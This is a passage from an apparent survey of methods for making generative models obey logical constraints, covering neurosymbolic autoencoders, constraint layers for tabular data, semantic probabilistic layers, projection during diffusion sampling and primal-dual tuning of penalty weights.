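VAEL's decoder receives the two digits but no information about their sum. A user can therefore replace the addition program with one for multiplication, subtraction or powers and generate images for the new task without retraining. In the Mario game, Misino and colleagues replaced the original program with two shortest-path programs, one moving up first and the other moving right first. VAEL then generated the sequence of states from a given starting image, with the same background. The evidence for these new programs consists of sample images, with no measured accuracy. Constrained adversarial networks also allow rules to be switched on and off after training, but only rules used during training.

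A model trained on sums may use the symbol for the left digit to describe the right one, because "3, 2" and "2, 3" have the same sum. This does no harm in addition or multiplication, but the problem appeared in subtraction, where a request for a difference of 1 could produce a picture of 2 followed by 3. Misino and colleagues fixed this by labelling the individual digits in 100 images, one for each pair. Whatever the program names its symbols, a model can satisfy every training label while giving them the wrong meanings. The later section on why outputs still break the rule covers the evidence on such shortcuts.

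### From consistent symbols to consistent pictures

When the user sets a condition, every world that ProbLog samples meets it, because worlds that violate it have probability zero. This guarantee applies to the symbols, not to the image decoded from them. The training objective never compares a newly generated image with the world that produced it, and the decoder learns to render symbols only by reconstructing training images.

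The 79.2% in the table roughly measures the gap. The classifier recognises 97% of single digits, so about 0.97² = 94% of the pairs would pass if VAEL's digits were as legible as real ones. Some of the shortfall may arise before the decoder. The published training procedure draws the label and the world separately from the same probabilities, and if the test did the same, a label of 5 could accompany a world with the digits 2 and 4. This cannot happen when the user fixes the sum first, but for that case the paper gives only examples, which it describes as always correct.

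The small weight on the KL term may also have contributed. It was only 0.00001 in the two-digit experiment, so training only weakly penalised latent vectors far from the prior. New images are generated from style vectors sampled from the prior, so the decoder may have received vectors unlike those used in training.

The Markov model of De Smet and colleagues, described in the section on text and other sequences, has the same gap. When they replaced its logical rules with a neural network and kept the rest of the framework, the share of images with the agent in the right place fell from 97% to 44.6% on the small grid and from 90% to 1.5% on the large one, where guessing would give 1%. The rules therefore also help the decoder, probably because symbols that follow them give it a reliable description of each image to learn from.

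### Continuous variables in the program

VAEL keeps handwriting style outside the logic program because ProbLog's variables have a finite number of values. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (De Smet, Marra and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction with a language called DeepSeaProbLog. A neural network can set the mean and spread of a continuous variable, and the rules can compare numbers. In one example, the weather counts as good if it is dry and warmer than 15 degrees, or if it is humid and below zero, which means snow.

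The system computes the discrete part exactly with a compiled circuit and estimates the continuous part by averaging over random samples. A comparison such as g(x) > 0 is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore replaces it with the logistic function σ(βg(x)), where β sets how sharp the threshold is. The bias in the gradient provably disappears as β grows without limit, but in practice the schedule for raising β has to be tuned.

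They used the language to build an autoencoder that learns from pairs of digit images and their difference. Each image's digit and style are variables in the program, so a user can set conditions on either. For the request "? − ? = 5", the logic finds the five possible pairs, from 5 − 0 to 9 − 4, and the decoder draws them. Given a picture of the second digit and the difference, the model infers the first digit and draws it in the same handwriting, without extra training. The results are again sample pictures, which don't show how often the drawn digits are wrong.

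### Logic over codes without names

One can also train the autoencoder first and add the logic afterwards. Fuxjaeger and Belle (2020), in *Logical Interpretations of Autoencoders*, trained a variational autoencoder that compresses each image into a short code of discrete values, 32 bits in their best model for handwritten digits. They then encoded the training images and learned a probabilistic sentential decision diagram over the codes and labels. This is a circuit like those that compute the semantic loss, with a probability added to each input of an OR gate. It represents a full probability distribution over the codes and labels, and one pass through the circuit gives the probability of any partial assignment.

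To generate an image of a 3, the algorithm fixes the label and samples the other bits one at a time in random order, each from its exact probability given the bits already fixed. The decoder then turns the code into an image. The same circuit can classify an image by finding the most probable label for its code.

Classification accuracy was 89.55% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.3% for a standard image classifier. It was 75% on pictures of clothing and 29% on a set of 47 letters and digits. Longer codes retain more detail but make it harder for the learning algorithm to find the connections between the bits. The algorithm ran for up to 72 hours. The model was fairly robust to bad labels. When each training image had one, two or three random extra labels, accuracy on digits fell to 85.0%, 82.1% and 71.8%.

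Two further tests show how much depends on supplying the logic. The first used pairs of images of 0 and 1, with a third value that was true if the digits differed, and the model predicted this value correctly 99.4% of the time. The second used all ten digits, with their sum as the third value, and accuracy fell to 9.92%. Always answering 9, the most common sum, would score about 10%, so the model had learned nothing useful about addition. The diagram records which bits tend to occur together, and the bits stand for visual features such as a slightly bent line. The model could learn the four combinations of 0 and 1 this way, but 100 pairs of digits were too many. VAEL avoided this problem because its program already defined addition.

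### MultiplexNet: a latent variable that picks an alternative

Many rules can be satisfied in several ways. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2022) uses a latent variable to choose among them. A logic solver first rewrites the rule as alternatives joined by "or", each a set of conditions joined by "and". For the two switches, the alternatives are "A on and B off" and "A off and B on".

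Each alternative has a fixed formula that converts the network's unrestricted output into values that satisfy it. If the rule is "x is at least 2 or at most −2" and the network's output is u, the formulas are

h₁(u) = 2 + ln(1 + e^u) and h₂(u) = −2 − ln(1 + e^(−u)).

For u = 0.5, the two formulas give 2.97 and −2.47, and their outputs are valid for every u. The change of coordinates described in the section on fuzzy logic uses the same kind of formula for rules that must all hold at once. MultiplexNet extends this approach to either-or rules.

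During training, the model does not know which alternative an example came from. It therefore tries all of them and maximises

Σ q(k) ( ln p(x | k) + ln p(k) − ln q(k) ),

where p(k) is the prior probability of alternative k and q(k) is the network's estimate that k is the right one. Like the VAE objective, this is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. Adding up all the alternatives avoids a random choice during training, which would complicate the gradient.

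In the switch example, each alternative fixes both switches, so the model only has to learn how often to choose each alternative. The paper's simplified objective instead assumes that the alternatives are equally likely in advance. Keeping those probabilities fixed would give a 50:50 mix.

In the first experiment, the data formed six rectangular patches, and the rule confined points to eight boxes, parts of which contained no data. A VAE with MultiplexNet fitted new data better than a plain VAE and a VAE with a logic penalty, for every training set from 100 to 1,000 points. The other two models put some points outside the boxes.

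In the second experiment, the model learned to identify handwritten digits without any labels. Each example consisted of four images that formed a correct sum, such as 7, 8, 1, 5 for 7 + 8 = 15. The rule had 100 alternatives, one for each pair of digits, and these are enough to identify every digit. Only 0 can fill all four places, because 0 + 0 = 00. The only other digit that appears in the third place is 1, and 1 + 1 = 02 then identifies 2, and so on. The model labelled 97.5% of new images correctly, averaged over the best five runs as chosen by validation loss. Results depended strongly on the random starting point, so training could fail even though only one labelling satisfied the rule.

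The third experiment trained a classifier on photographs from 100 classes, sorted into 20 groups such as trees. The rule required the network to assign at least a set share of the total probability to one group.

| Model | Rule satisfied | Correct group | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 83.8% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
| Logic penalty | 85.8% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| MultiplexNet | 100% | 85.4% | 74.4% |

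MultiplexNet always satisfied the rule but put 14.6% of the photographs in the wrong group. The rule requires confidence in some group, whether or not it is the right one.

The number of alternatives is the main practical limit. A rule with 20 separate either-or choices can have about a million alternatives, and the training objective sums over all of them. Hoernle and colleagues also point out that some knowledge is hard to express in terms of the output. For example, "dogs have four legs" is hard to write as a condition on pixels, and the condition would be wrong for a photograph that shows only a dog's head.

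### Inferring the relations from examples

Structure varies from one poem or tune to the next, so no single fixed rule fits them all. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Generative Models for Sequence Data with Relational Constraints*, Young, Du and Bastani (2022) extract the structure of each training example and learn to generate new structures. The user supplies only a list of possible relations and a way of testing each one. For poems, the relations were rhyme and equal metre. For music, they were 20 relations between bars, such as the same rhythm, or the same melody at a higher or lower pitch.

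The constraint solver Z3 then searches for a compact description of each training example. It chooses a few lines as prototypes, links every line to exactly one of them, and records the relations that hold between the two. It looks for groups in which the lines resemble their prototype and each other, and for prototypes that differ from one another. The result is a short logic program, so this step is called program synthesis. A ten-line poem needs ten links, whereas a full description would cover all 45 pairs of lines.

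A variational autoencoder learns the distribution of these structures. To write a new poem, it generates a structure, and a second model fills in the lines. Young and colleagues tried three methods for the second step:

- Rejection sampling draws a line repeatedly from a pretrained model until it has the required relations.
- A graph network generates all the parts at once, with a training penalty for breaking the relations.
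- An optimiser builds each part to satisfy as many relations as possible while keeping it realistic.

They trained on 2,223 folk songs and 2,700 poems. To measure structure, they extracted the relations from generated and human works and trained a network to tell the two apart. The score in the table is that network's loss, which is about 0.69 if it can only guess. The distance measures how much the content of generated works differs from that of human works, so lower is better.

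| Method | Music: structure | Music: distance | Poems: structure | Poems: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 0.54 | 43.4 | 0.69 | 21.5 |
| Graph network | 0.63 | 32.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Optimiser | 0.43 | 37.5 | 0.62 | 13.5 |
| Best other system on each measure | 0.51 | 39.9 | 0.56 | 14.3 |

The graph network was clearly best for music. When it received all pairwise relations instead of the compact description, its structure score fell from 0.63 to 0.42, so the synthesis step matters. The optimiser scored 0.43, below every outside system, although the paper says that it also captured musical structure well. A simpler classifier could still distinguish the structure of the graph network's songs from that of human songs 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

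For poems, rejection sampling produced structures that the network could not distinguish from human ones. With random structures instead of learned ones, the score was 0.59. In a study with 50 participants, the poems with learned structures received an average of 3.66 points, against 3.30 for a fine-tuned GPT-2. They did better on rhyme and metre (3.59 against 3.12) and on lyricism (3.81 against 2.90) but worse on coherence (3.59 against 3.91). The researchers think coherence suffered because they filled in the lines with BERT, a language model that writes less well than GPT-2. They chose BERT because it can write a line backwards from the rhyming word. GPT-2 did not complete a single poem in several hours when it had to search for ones with a given rhyme and metre.

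Rejection sampling enforces the relations as far as the tests for rhyme and metre are correct, while the graph network and the optimiser only make the relations more likely to hold. The user can also edit the structure before the second step, for example to make the last two lines rhyme with the two before them.

### Learning the logic program as well

VAEL requires a hand-written program. *Generating by Understanding* (2023) introduced AbdGen, which learns missing rules together with the symbols. Its encoder separates an image into a symbol and a style. The training data include images that follow the hidden rule and images that break it, and only a few images have labelled symbols. A logic system assigns provisional symbols to the rest, searches for a rule that fits all the examples, and gradually corrects the symbols.

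The search is slow because the logic system has many rules to consider and no gradients to follow. Templates called meta-rules fix the possible shapes of a rule, and adding more of them makes the system more general but slows the search. *Pre-Training Meta-Rule Selection Policy for Visual Generative Abductive Learning* (2025) trains a small network to choose the relevant templates. The training takes little compute because it uses symbols without images. The reward is zero if no rule can be found with the chosen templates and 2^(n − m) otherwise, where n is the number of available templates and m is the number chosen. With six templates available, the reward is 16 for success with two and 8 for success with three. The network was also fairly tolerant of wrongly guessed symbols, which are common early in AbdGen's training.

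*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) applies the Markov models described above to planning, learning what each action does when the true state is hidden and only images or similar data are available. For each action, a network estimates whether each fact becomes true, becomes false or plays some other role. Picking up block A, for example, should make "holding A" true. The model builds the rules of the planning language into its state changes, so an action cannot add a fact that is already true.

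### Replacing the neural decoder with a program

If an ordinary program decodes the symbols, there is no gap between them and the output. This is possible when the symbols describe the output completely, which is easier to achieve for graphs and diagrams than for photographs.

*Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees* (2026) takes this approach to generating graphs. A neural network turns a latent vector into a blueprint, which lists the building blocks, the earlier block each one attaches to, and the type of connection. A symbolic assembler builds the graph from the blueprint. The paper proves that every training graph can be built from some blueprint, so the assembler does not prevent the model from matching the data. How closely it matches then depends on how well the network learns the distribution of blueprints, except where hard constraints exclude some of the graphs.

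*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies a similar idea to visual puzzles. Each puzzle has six panels that follow a hidden rule and six that break it. The model learns to identify the rule and, in a separate task, to write a program that draws new panels for a given rule. Running the program with different random seeds gives different panels. The program draws the panels without a neural network, but the model can express the rule wrongly when it writes the program, so a panel can still break the rule.

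## Layers and filters that guarantee the rule

Soft training raises validity, but some invalid samples nearly always remain. Rejection sampling removes them without changing the relative proportions of the valid ones, and soft training makes it faster. If training raises a two-switch model's validity from 46% to 86%, the average number of attempts per valid sample falls from 2.2 to 1.2. Rejection fails when a model almost never produces a valid sample, which is common with tabular data. Other methods therefore move invalid samples to nearby valid points, or restrict the distribution so that it contains no invalid outputs.

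### Correcting a table one column at a time

Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, built a constraint layer for models that generate rows of a table. The layer enforces rules that are all linear inequalities. For example, in a dataset of intensive care patients, each patient's highest haemoglobin level cannot be below their lowest. The layer comes directly after the model's output and adjusts the features in a fixed order.

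Suppose the rules are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5, and the layer handles x₁ first.

1. Before training, a program works backwards from the last feature. A value for x₂ must be above 5 and no higher than x₁, so one exists only if x₁ > 5. The program adds x₁ > 5 to the rules.
2. When the model produces a row, the layer compares x₁ with its limits. It moves a value outside the limits to the nearest one and leaves any other value alone.
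3. The layer puts the final x₁ into the rules for x₂ and repeats the comparison.

In the row (7, 3), x₁ stays at 7 and x₂ rises to just above 5, say 5.1. The row (3, 3) becomes (5.1, 5.1). Without the derived rule, the layer would leave x₁ at 3, and no value of x₂ could be both above 5 and at most 3. The derivation uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, as does the change of coordinates for Logic Tensor Network GANs.

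Stoian and colleagues tested the layer on five kinds of generative model, including three GANs and a VAE. The table shows how often the models broke at least one rule without the layer.

| Dataset | Number of rules | Invalid rows, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing web pages | 8 | 3.0% to 11.1% |
| Intensive-care patients | 31 | 78.2% to 99.9% |
| Loans | 4 | 3.9% to 100% |
| Credit lines | 7 | 41.6% to 57.0% |
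| Steel plate defects | 4 | 63.7% to 74.3% |
| News articles | 5 | 44.8% to 72.6% |

With the layer, no row in any run broke a rule. Generating 1,000 rows took at most 0.03 seconds longer in 29 of 30 cases.

To measure quality, the researchers trained classifiers on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. Training a generator with the layer in place raised the classifiers' average F1 score for four of the five models, by at most 0.065, and left the fifth unchanged. Adding the layer to a finished generator gives the same guarantee but changed the average F1 score by no more than 0.005. Other classifiers could easily tell synthetic rows from real ones, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.93 even when the generators were trained with the layer.

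### Rows on the boundary, and the order of the features

The layer moves an invalid value to the nearest limit, so corrected rows collect at the rule's boundary. Stoian and colleagues checked this for three rules by counting the rows in a narrow band around the boundary. For the rule about credit lines, 86.0% of rows from models with the layer were in the band, against 85.7% of the real rows. For steel plates, the figures were 64.2% and 68.4%. Without the layer, the share was far too low, at 51.1% for credit lines and 16.9% for steel plates.

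So the pile-up in these datasets resembles the real data. However, the band was about 1% as wide as the data, too coarse to reveal the failure on molecular energies described in the section on fuzzy logic. In that case, such a band would have contained nearly all the real rows and all the corrected ones.

The order of the features also matters. Under the rule x₁ ≥ x₂, the row (6, 9) becomes (6, 6) if the layer handles x₁ first and (9, 9) if it handles x₂ first. Stoian and colleagues recommend starting with the features that the model has learned best, and they tried two ways of ranking them. For three of the five models, a random order gave a lower F1 score than no layer. One GAN, for example, scored 0.463 without the layer, 0.453 with a random order and 0.485 with the best order.

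### Rules with alternatives

Linear inequalities that must all hold cannot express "or". *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the layer to rules that combine inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a feature must be between 1 and 9 and, if it is above 4, must be at least 6. The allowed values are 1 to 4 and 6 to 9, and the layer moves any other value to the nearest end of an allowed range. So 4.5 becomes 4, 5.5 becomes 6 and 11 becomes 9.

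The limits can themselves be features. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ replace 1, 4, 6 and 9, the program derives the rule x₁ ≤ x₄. It also derives that x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄, since otherwise both ranges would be empty. MultiplexNet, the method that picks an alternative with a latent variable, also handles "or" but needs a full list of the alternatives. The extended layer does not need such a list, although the number of derived rules can grow very quickly in the worst case.

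One rule for a dataset of house sales says that a house in postcode 98004 or 98005 costs more than $400,000. Without a layer, every row generated by the five models broke the dataset's rules. The older layer, applied only to the linear rules, still left between 2.6% and 100% of rows invalid, depending on the model, while the new layer left none invalid.

Rejection sampling produced no valid rows for the house dataset in 24 hours. On the four other datasets, it lowered the F1 score of classifiers trained on the rows in 17 of 20 comparisons, whereas the new layer raised the score in 19 of 20. In the worst case, discarding invalid rows cut one model's score from 0.325 to 0.024 even though only about 17% of its rows broke the rules, perhaps because those rows included most of a rare class. The new layer's advantage over the older one was smaller, with a higher F1 score in 13 of 20 comparisons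 and no significant difference on two other measures.

### Restricting the distribution

Moving a sample to the nearest valid point ignores how probable that point is under the model. An alternative is to remove the invalid outcomes from the distribution and rescale the rest. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) does this for yes-or-no features with a layer that replaces the last layer of a network. The layer sets the probability of each invalid outcome to 0 and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. For the two switches, this gives the same 61:39 mix as before.

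Posterior regularisation trains the model towards the same distribution, but the model may be unable to reproduce it. The layer produces it exactly because its outputs no longer have to be independent. Training with the layer uses the ordinary likelihood of the data without a penalty, so nothing pushes the model towards a single valid answer.

The total comes from two circuits, one for the network's distribution and one for the rule. If both divide up the variables the same way, the computation takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. A second version uses only the rule's circuit, and the network sets a weight on each input of the circuit's OR gates. Here the weights are 0.61 for "A on and B off" and 0.39 for "A off and B on".

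Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on prediction tasks. On the 12-by-12 *Warcraft* maps, it got 78.2% of paths completely right, compared with 59.4% for the semantic loss. All of its paths were valid. The compiled circuit for this rule had a size of about 10 billion, while MultiplexNet would have needed trillions of alternatives.

### Exact sums

Li and colleagues, whose tests on image brightness appear in the first section, apply the same idea to linear equations between continuous values. The network predicts a normal distribution for the values, and the method conditions that distribution on the equations.

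Suppose a network predicts x₁ = 4 with a standard deviation of 3 and x₂ = 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two must add up to 10. Their sum is 3 short.

| Method | Result | Relative probability density |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint layer, x₁ first | (4, 6) | 1 |
| Nearest valid point | (5.5, 4.5) | 26 |
| Conditioning | (6.7, 3.3) | 57 |

Conditioning splits the shortfall between the two values in proportion to their variances, 9 to 1, so the less certain value changes more. The result is still a normal distribution, so the model can sample from it exactly.

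Training is harder, because it needs the gradient of the loss through a random sample. If the constrained values are the model's output and the loss is the absolute or squared error, the average loss has an exact formula. In other cases, Li and colleagues replace the sample in the gradient calculation with a smooth function of the network's predictions. Of the six functions they compared, the mean of the conditioned distribution worked best. In the example, raising the prediction for x₁ by 1 raises the first mean by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, so the gradient preserves the sum. Using the unconditioned density was about as bad as using a random gradient. Surprisingly, the conditioned density was also about that bad in tests where the true gradient was known.

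The next table shows the reconstruction loss on handwritten digits with a fixed total brightness, where lower is better.

| Model | No constraint | Constraint layer | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 15.00 | 37.11 | 12.79 |
| Ladder VAE | 23.06 | 37.46 | 23.40 |
| Graph VAE | 15.45 | 28.29 | 12.73 |

Both methods eliminated violations, but the constraint layer more than doubled the standard VAE's loss. For diffusion models, conditioning only the last denoising step was enough to make every image valid. On four sets of photographs, the Fréchet inception distance improved by 0.15 to 0.42, for example from 4.17 to 3.81 on CIFAR-10.

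In a test on crystals whose atomic charges must sum to zero, the average error was 0.327 for the constraint layer and 0.0245 for conditioning. An earlier method that also splits the correction according to variance had an error of 0.0251, which differs from conditioning's by less than the spread between runs. So in this test, how a method splits the correction mattered much more than the new training method. The approach works only for linear equations and normal distributions.

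### Filtering choices one at a time

DDGan, a 2019 system for generating schedules, combines a GAN that learns people's unstated preferences with a decision diagram that enforces operational rules. This kind of diagram takes the decisions in order, with an arrow for each allowed choice, so every complete path is an allowed schedule. DDGan's abstract describes a filter on the generated solutions, although some later papers describe the system as encoding the rules in the latent space. The abstract reports that the schedules "better satisfy" the operational constraints, not that they always satisfy them.

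A filter that only blocks forbidden choices changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. If the two-switch model sets A first, A is on with probability 0.7 and the filter then forces B off, so "A only" appears 70% of the time. If it sets B first, "A only" appears 40% of the time. The correct figure is 61%. To get it, the filter must weight each choice by the probability of completing it validly, which is 0.4 after "A on" and 0.6 after "A off". Computing these weights is the difficult part, and the semantic probabilistic layer does it with its circuits.

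### CASPER

Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, avoid those weights. Their layer is for predictors, which give one answer to each input, so it does not have to preserve a mix. It works in three steps:

1. Before training, a program fixes an order for the variables and works backwards. Wherever earlier choices could leave a variable with no allowed value, it adds a rule against those choices.
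2. For each input, the network gives probabilities for the values of every variable. The layer takes the variables in order and finds the values that the earlier choices still allow.
3. If the most probable value is allowed, the layer keeps it. Otherwise it picks the most probable allowed value and adjusts the probabilities to put that value first.

Suppose a network gives an object probabilities of 0.3 for yellow, 0.5 for red and 0.2 for blue, but the rules require yellow. With a margin of 0.01, the layer changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. This adjustment blocks part of the training gradient, which Konathala and colleagues restore by adding a penalty on the size of the adjustment.

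The final answer is the same as choosing the most probable allowed value at each step, so it can depend on the order of the steps. The switches end at "A only" if A comes first and at "B only", the less likely of the two, if B comes first.

The table shows results on *Warcraft* maps. The approximate methods use logic during training but do not enforce it on the final answer.

| Method | Valid, 12 × 12 | Cheapest, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Cheapest, 30 × 30 |
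|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CTSketch (approximate) | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSoftLog (approximate) | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| CASPER, added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER, throughout | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER, removed after training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from applying the layer to the final answer. A network trained with the layer and then used without it was no better than a plain network on the smaller maps, so it had not learned the rule. On the larger maps, every path was valid, but 88% did not have the lowest cost and only 40.5% were within 10% of it. A network that predicts the cost of each tile and passes those costs to a shortest-path program would also always give a valid path, but Konathala and colleagues treat that as a different task.

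The semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example even on the small maps. This is weak evidence of what the layer can do, because Ahmed and colleagues had already run it on maps of that size with a different encoding of the rule. Their layer got 78.2% of paths exactly right and CASPER got 73.9%, but the two experiments are not directly comparable.

The Sudoku test used 10,000 puzzles whose clues were images of handwritten digits. One network read the clues and another filled in the grid. With CASPER, the networks completed 66.0% of grids correctly, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch and 18.9% for A-NeSI, another approximate method. The full system then blanked out unreliable cells and passed the rest to an ordinary solver, which narrowed the gap, with CASPER at 84.7% and CTSketch at 81.0%. According to the paper, the layer enforces the rule against duplicates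 separately for each row, column and box, so the guarantee may not cover the whole grid at once.

This may be a way to keep compilation manageable. The computation required grows exponentially with the "conflict width", the largest number of earlier variables that the original and derived rules tie to any one variable. With ten possible values and a width of five, the bound involves a million combinations per variable. The path rule is easy to compile because each position depends only on the one before, as in the relational Markov models described earlier. This encoding allows a path to revisit a square, so the program removes loops afterwards.

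### Projecting during sampling

Diffusion and flow models can also move the sample to the nearest valid point (projection) at any stage of sampling. *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026) shows that this can distort the distribution even when the valid points form a straight line, because ordinary noise moves a point both away from the line and along it, and projection undoes only the first movement. The paper therefore adds noise only at right angles to the valid set, so that projection returns each point to where it started.

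The best time to project is less clear. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (2025) points out that an early correction passes through more steps and can distort the path more, so it uses looser rules at first and tightens them towards the end. However, *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling* (2026) warns that projecting only at the end makes the sample valid but generally cannot undo the steps already taken outside the valid set.

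*Chance-constrained Flow Matching* cites a theorem that exact projection onto a valid region without dents or gaps cannot increase the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples would have to move to match the target distribution. This is compatible with the molecular results above, because correcting a tiny energy difference barely moves a sample. For curved sets, finding the nearest point often takes too much computation. *Generative modeling of conditional probability distributions on the level-sets of collective variables* (2025) adds that projection does not necessarily bring the samples closer to the target distribution, so the model must already be accurate.

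### Rules that someone has to write down

Every guarantee in this section covers only what a formula states. Stoian and colleagues could use only datasets whose rules were published or that they understood well enough to write rules for. In the news dataset, the rules mention 9 of 60 features, and the layer does nothing about errors in the other 51. Where a formula only approximates what people want, as with the list of words blocked in GPT-2, outputs that all satisfy it can still have the problem it was meant to prevent.

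## Setting the strength of a constraint and its cost in diversity and fidelity

A penalty has a weight that someone must choose, whereas a layer or filter that guarantees the rule is satisfied has no strength to adjust. Raising the weight usually increases validity but can also make the samples less varied or less like the data. How much of that loss is avoidable depends on whether the training data obey the rule.

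### When the data obey the rule

If every training example is valid, a model that matches the data distribution exactly produces only valid samples. In principle, full validity then requires no loss of diversity or fidelity. Any loss comes from a network that cannot represent the distribution or from imperfect training.

In the two-switch example, suppose "A only" makes up 61% of the data and "B only" 39%, but the model is limited to setting the switches independently. Training minimises KL(data ‖ model) plus λ times the probability of an invalid output. The best model for each weight λ is as follows.

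| λ | Validity | "B only" among valid samples | KL(data ‖ model), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 29% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 57% | 17% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 68% | 6% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 82% | 1% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 91% | 0.3% | 1.73 |

A model with a separate probability for each outcome would have 100% validity and a divergence of zero at every weight. The loss of diversity and fidelity in the table therefore comes entirely from the independence of the switches. In larger models, enforcing a rule that the data obey can improve fidelity, as it did when Li and colleagues fixed the total brightness of generated photographs.

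### The price when some data break the rule

Suppose instead that only a share v of the data is valid, and the model must reach a higher validity b. The divergence KL(data ‖ model) splits into three parts. One compares the valid share of the data with that of the model, one compares the proportions among valid outputs, and one compares the proportions among invalid outputs. The last two are zero if the model keeps the data's proportions within each group. The first grows as the model's validity rises above v, so the best model stops exactly at b. It multiplies the probability of every valid output by b/v and that of every invalid output by (1 − b)/(1 − v). Huan and colleagues reach the same solution with Lagrange multipliers. Substituting it into the divergence gives the price:

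price = v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

If the data follow the original two-switch distribution, v = 0.46. For b = 0.9, the best model makes each valid outcome 1.96 times as likely as in the data and each invalid one 0.19 times as likely.

| Target validity b | Price, nats | Weight λ that gives this validity |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 4.9 |
| 99% | 1.80 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 3.04 | 540 |
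| 100% | infinite | none |

As the valid share nears 100%, each tenfold cut in the invalid share adds another 1.24 nats of loss. The loss is much smaller if the data are nearly clean. With 96% valid data and a target of 99.5%, it is 0.05 nats.

When the model produces only valid outputs, the divergence from the data to the model is infinite because the data contain invalid outcomes to which the model gives zero probability. The divergence from the model to the data is only 0.78 nats. If the invalid examples are mistakes, such as corrupted measurements, the model should not reproduce them. It should then be compared with only the valid part of the data, and a model that matches that part has lost nothing.

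### Fixed and ramped weights

The last column of the table is the slope of the fidelity loss, (1 − v)/(1 − b) − v/b. Training with weight λ raises validity until this slope reaches λ. To choose λ for 99% validity, a user would therefore need to know the slope at that point in advance, which requires knowing v and having a model flexible enough to follow the formula. In practice, people try several weights.

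Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their tests, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer search between these groups might well find a weight that works, but each trial takes a full training run.

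Sometimes no penalty weight gives the best solution that satisfies the constraint. One example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x ≈ 0.52. Adding a penalty c sin x gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Neural networks can have trade-offs of this shape too, so a small change in the weight can move a model from violating a rule to satisfying it but doing much worse on its main objective.

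Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty weight doesn't show how strict the requirement is. Lowering the weight relaxes the rule but looks like routine tuning, whereas lowering a stated target from 99% to 95% openly relaxes it. They accept penalties for preferences rather than requirements.

The Mario and Logic Tensor Network experiments increase the constraint's weight during training so that the model learns the data first, but the final weight still has to be chosen. Di Liello and colleagues required their levels to keep 80% of the pipe tiles, which in effect set a minimum for one aspect of fidelity, and accepted whatever validity resulted.

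### Adjusting the weight automatically

Primal-dual methods start from the validity the user wants and let the algorithm find the weight. They alternate between training the model with the current λ (the primal step) and correcting λ (the dual step):

new λ = max(0, λ + η(b − measured validity)),

where η is a step size. If validity is too low, λ rises. If it is above the target, λ falls and training can concentrate on the data. For the two switches with a target of 90% and η = 10, the first correction raises λ from 0 to 10 × (0.90 − 0.46) = 4.4. A flexible model then reaches 89% validity, and later corrections bring λ to 4.9.

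In the 70% test, Ramirez and colleagues used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy there was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. The method added about 5% to the computation in this test and under 2% in another. The choice of step size still matters, since the five smallest were too slow to reach the target and λ can oscillate if the model and the weight keep overcorrecting in response to each other. On the cosine problem, the plain method fails without an additional damping term.

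They also warn that a rule satisfied on training data may fail on new data. This matters less for a generative model, because we can measure validity on as many fresh samples as we like.

Generating those samples takes the most computation. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) describes this problem for diffusion models, where each correction of λ during training requires running the whole denoising process to get clean samples. It therefore corrects λ during sampling, so that λ responds to violations immediately. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024) keeps the corrections in training, and its trained model samples as fast as an ordinary one however many constraints there are. Its constraints apply to whole distributions, such as staying within a set KL divergence of a reference, so it does not control the validity of single samples.

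### Primal-Dual Flow Matching

Huan and colleagues' method applies the same idea to the validity of single samples. It needs only a program that checks whether a finished sample is valid. The program's yes-or-no output has no useful gradient, so the method trains a second network, the predictor, to estimate from an unfinished sample whether the finished one will be valid.

1. Train an ordinary flow model on all the data, including invalid examples.
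2. Generate samples with it, check each finished one, and train the predictor on the unfinished points along the way, labelled with the final answer.
3. Measure validity and set λ to η times the shortfall from the target.
4. Train the flow model on its usual loss plus a term, weighted by λ, that turns each step of the flow in the direction that raises the predictor's estimate. Retrain the predictor as the flow changes.
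5. Measure validity on new samples, correct λ, and return to step 4.

The predictor avoids the problem with predicted averages described earlier because its labels come from applying the rule to finished samples.

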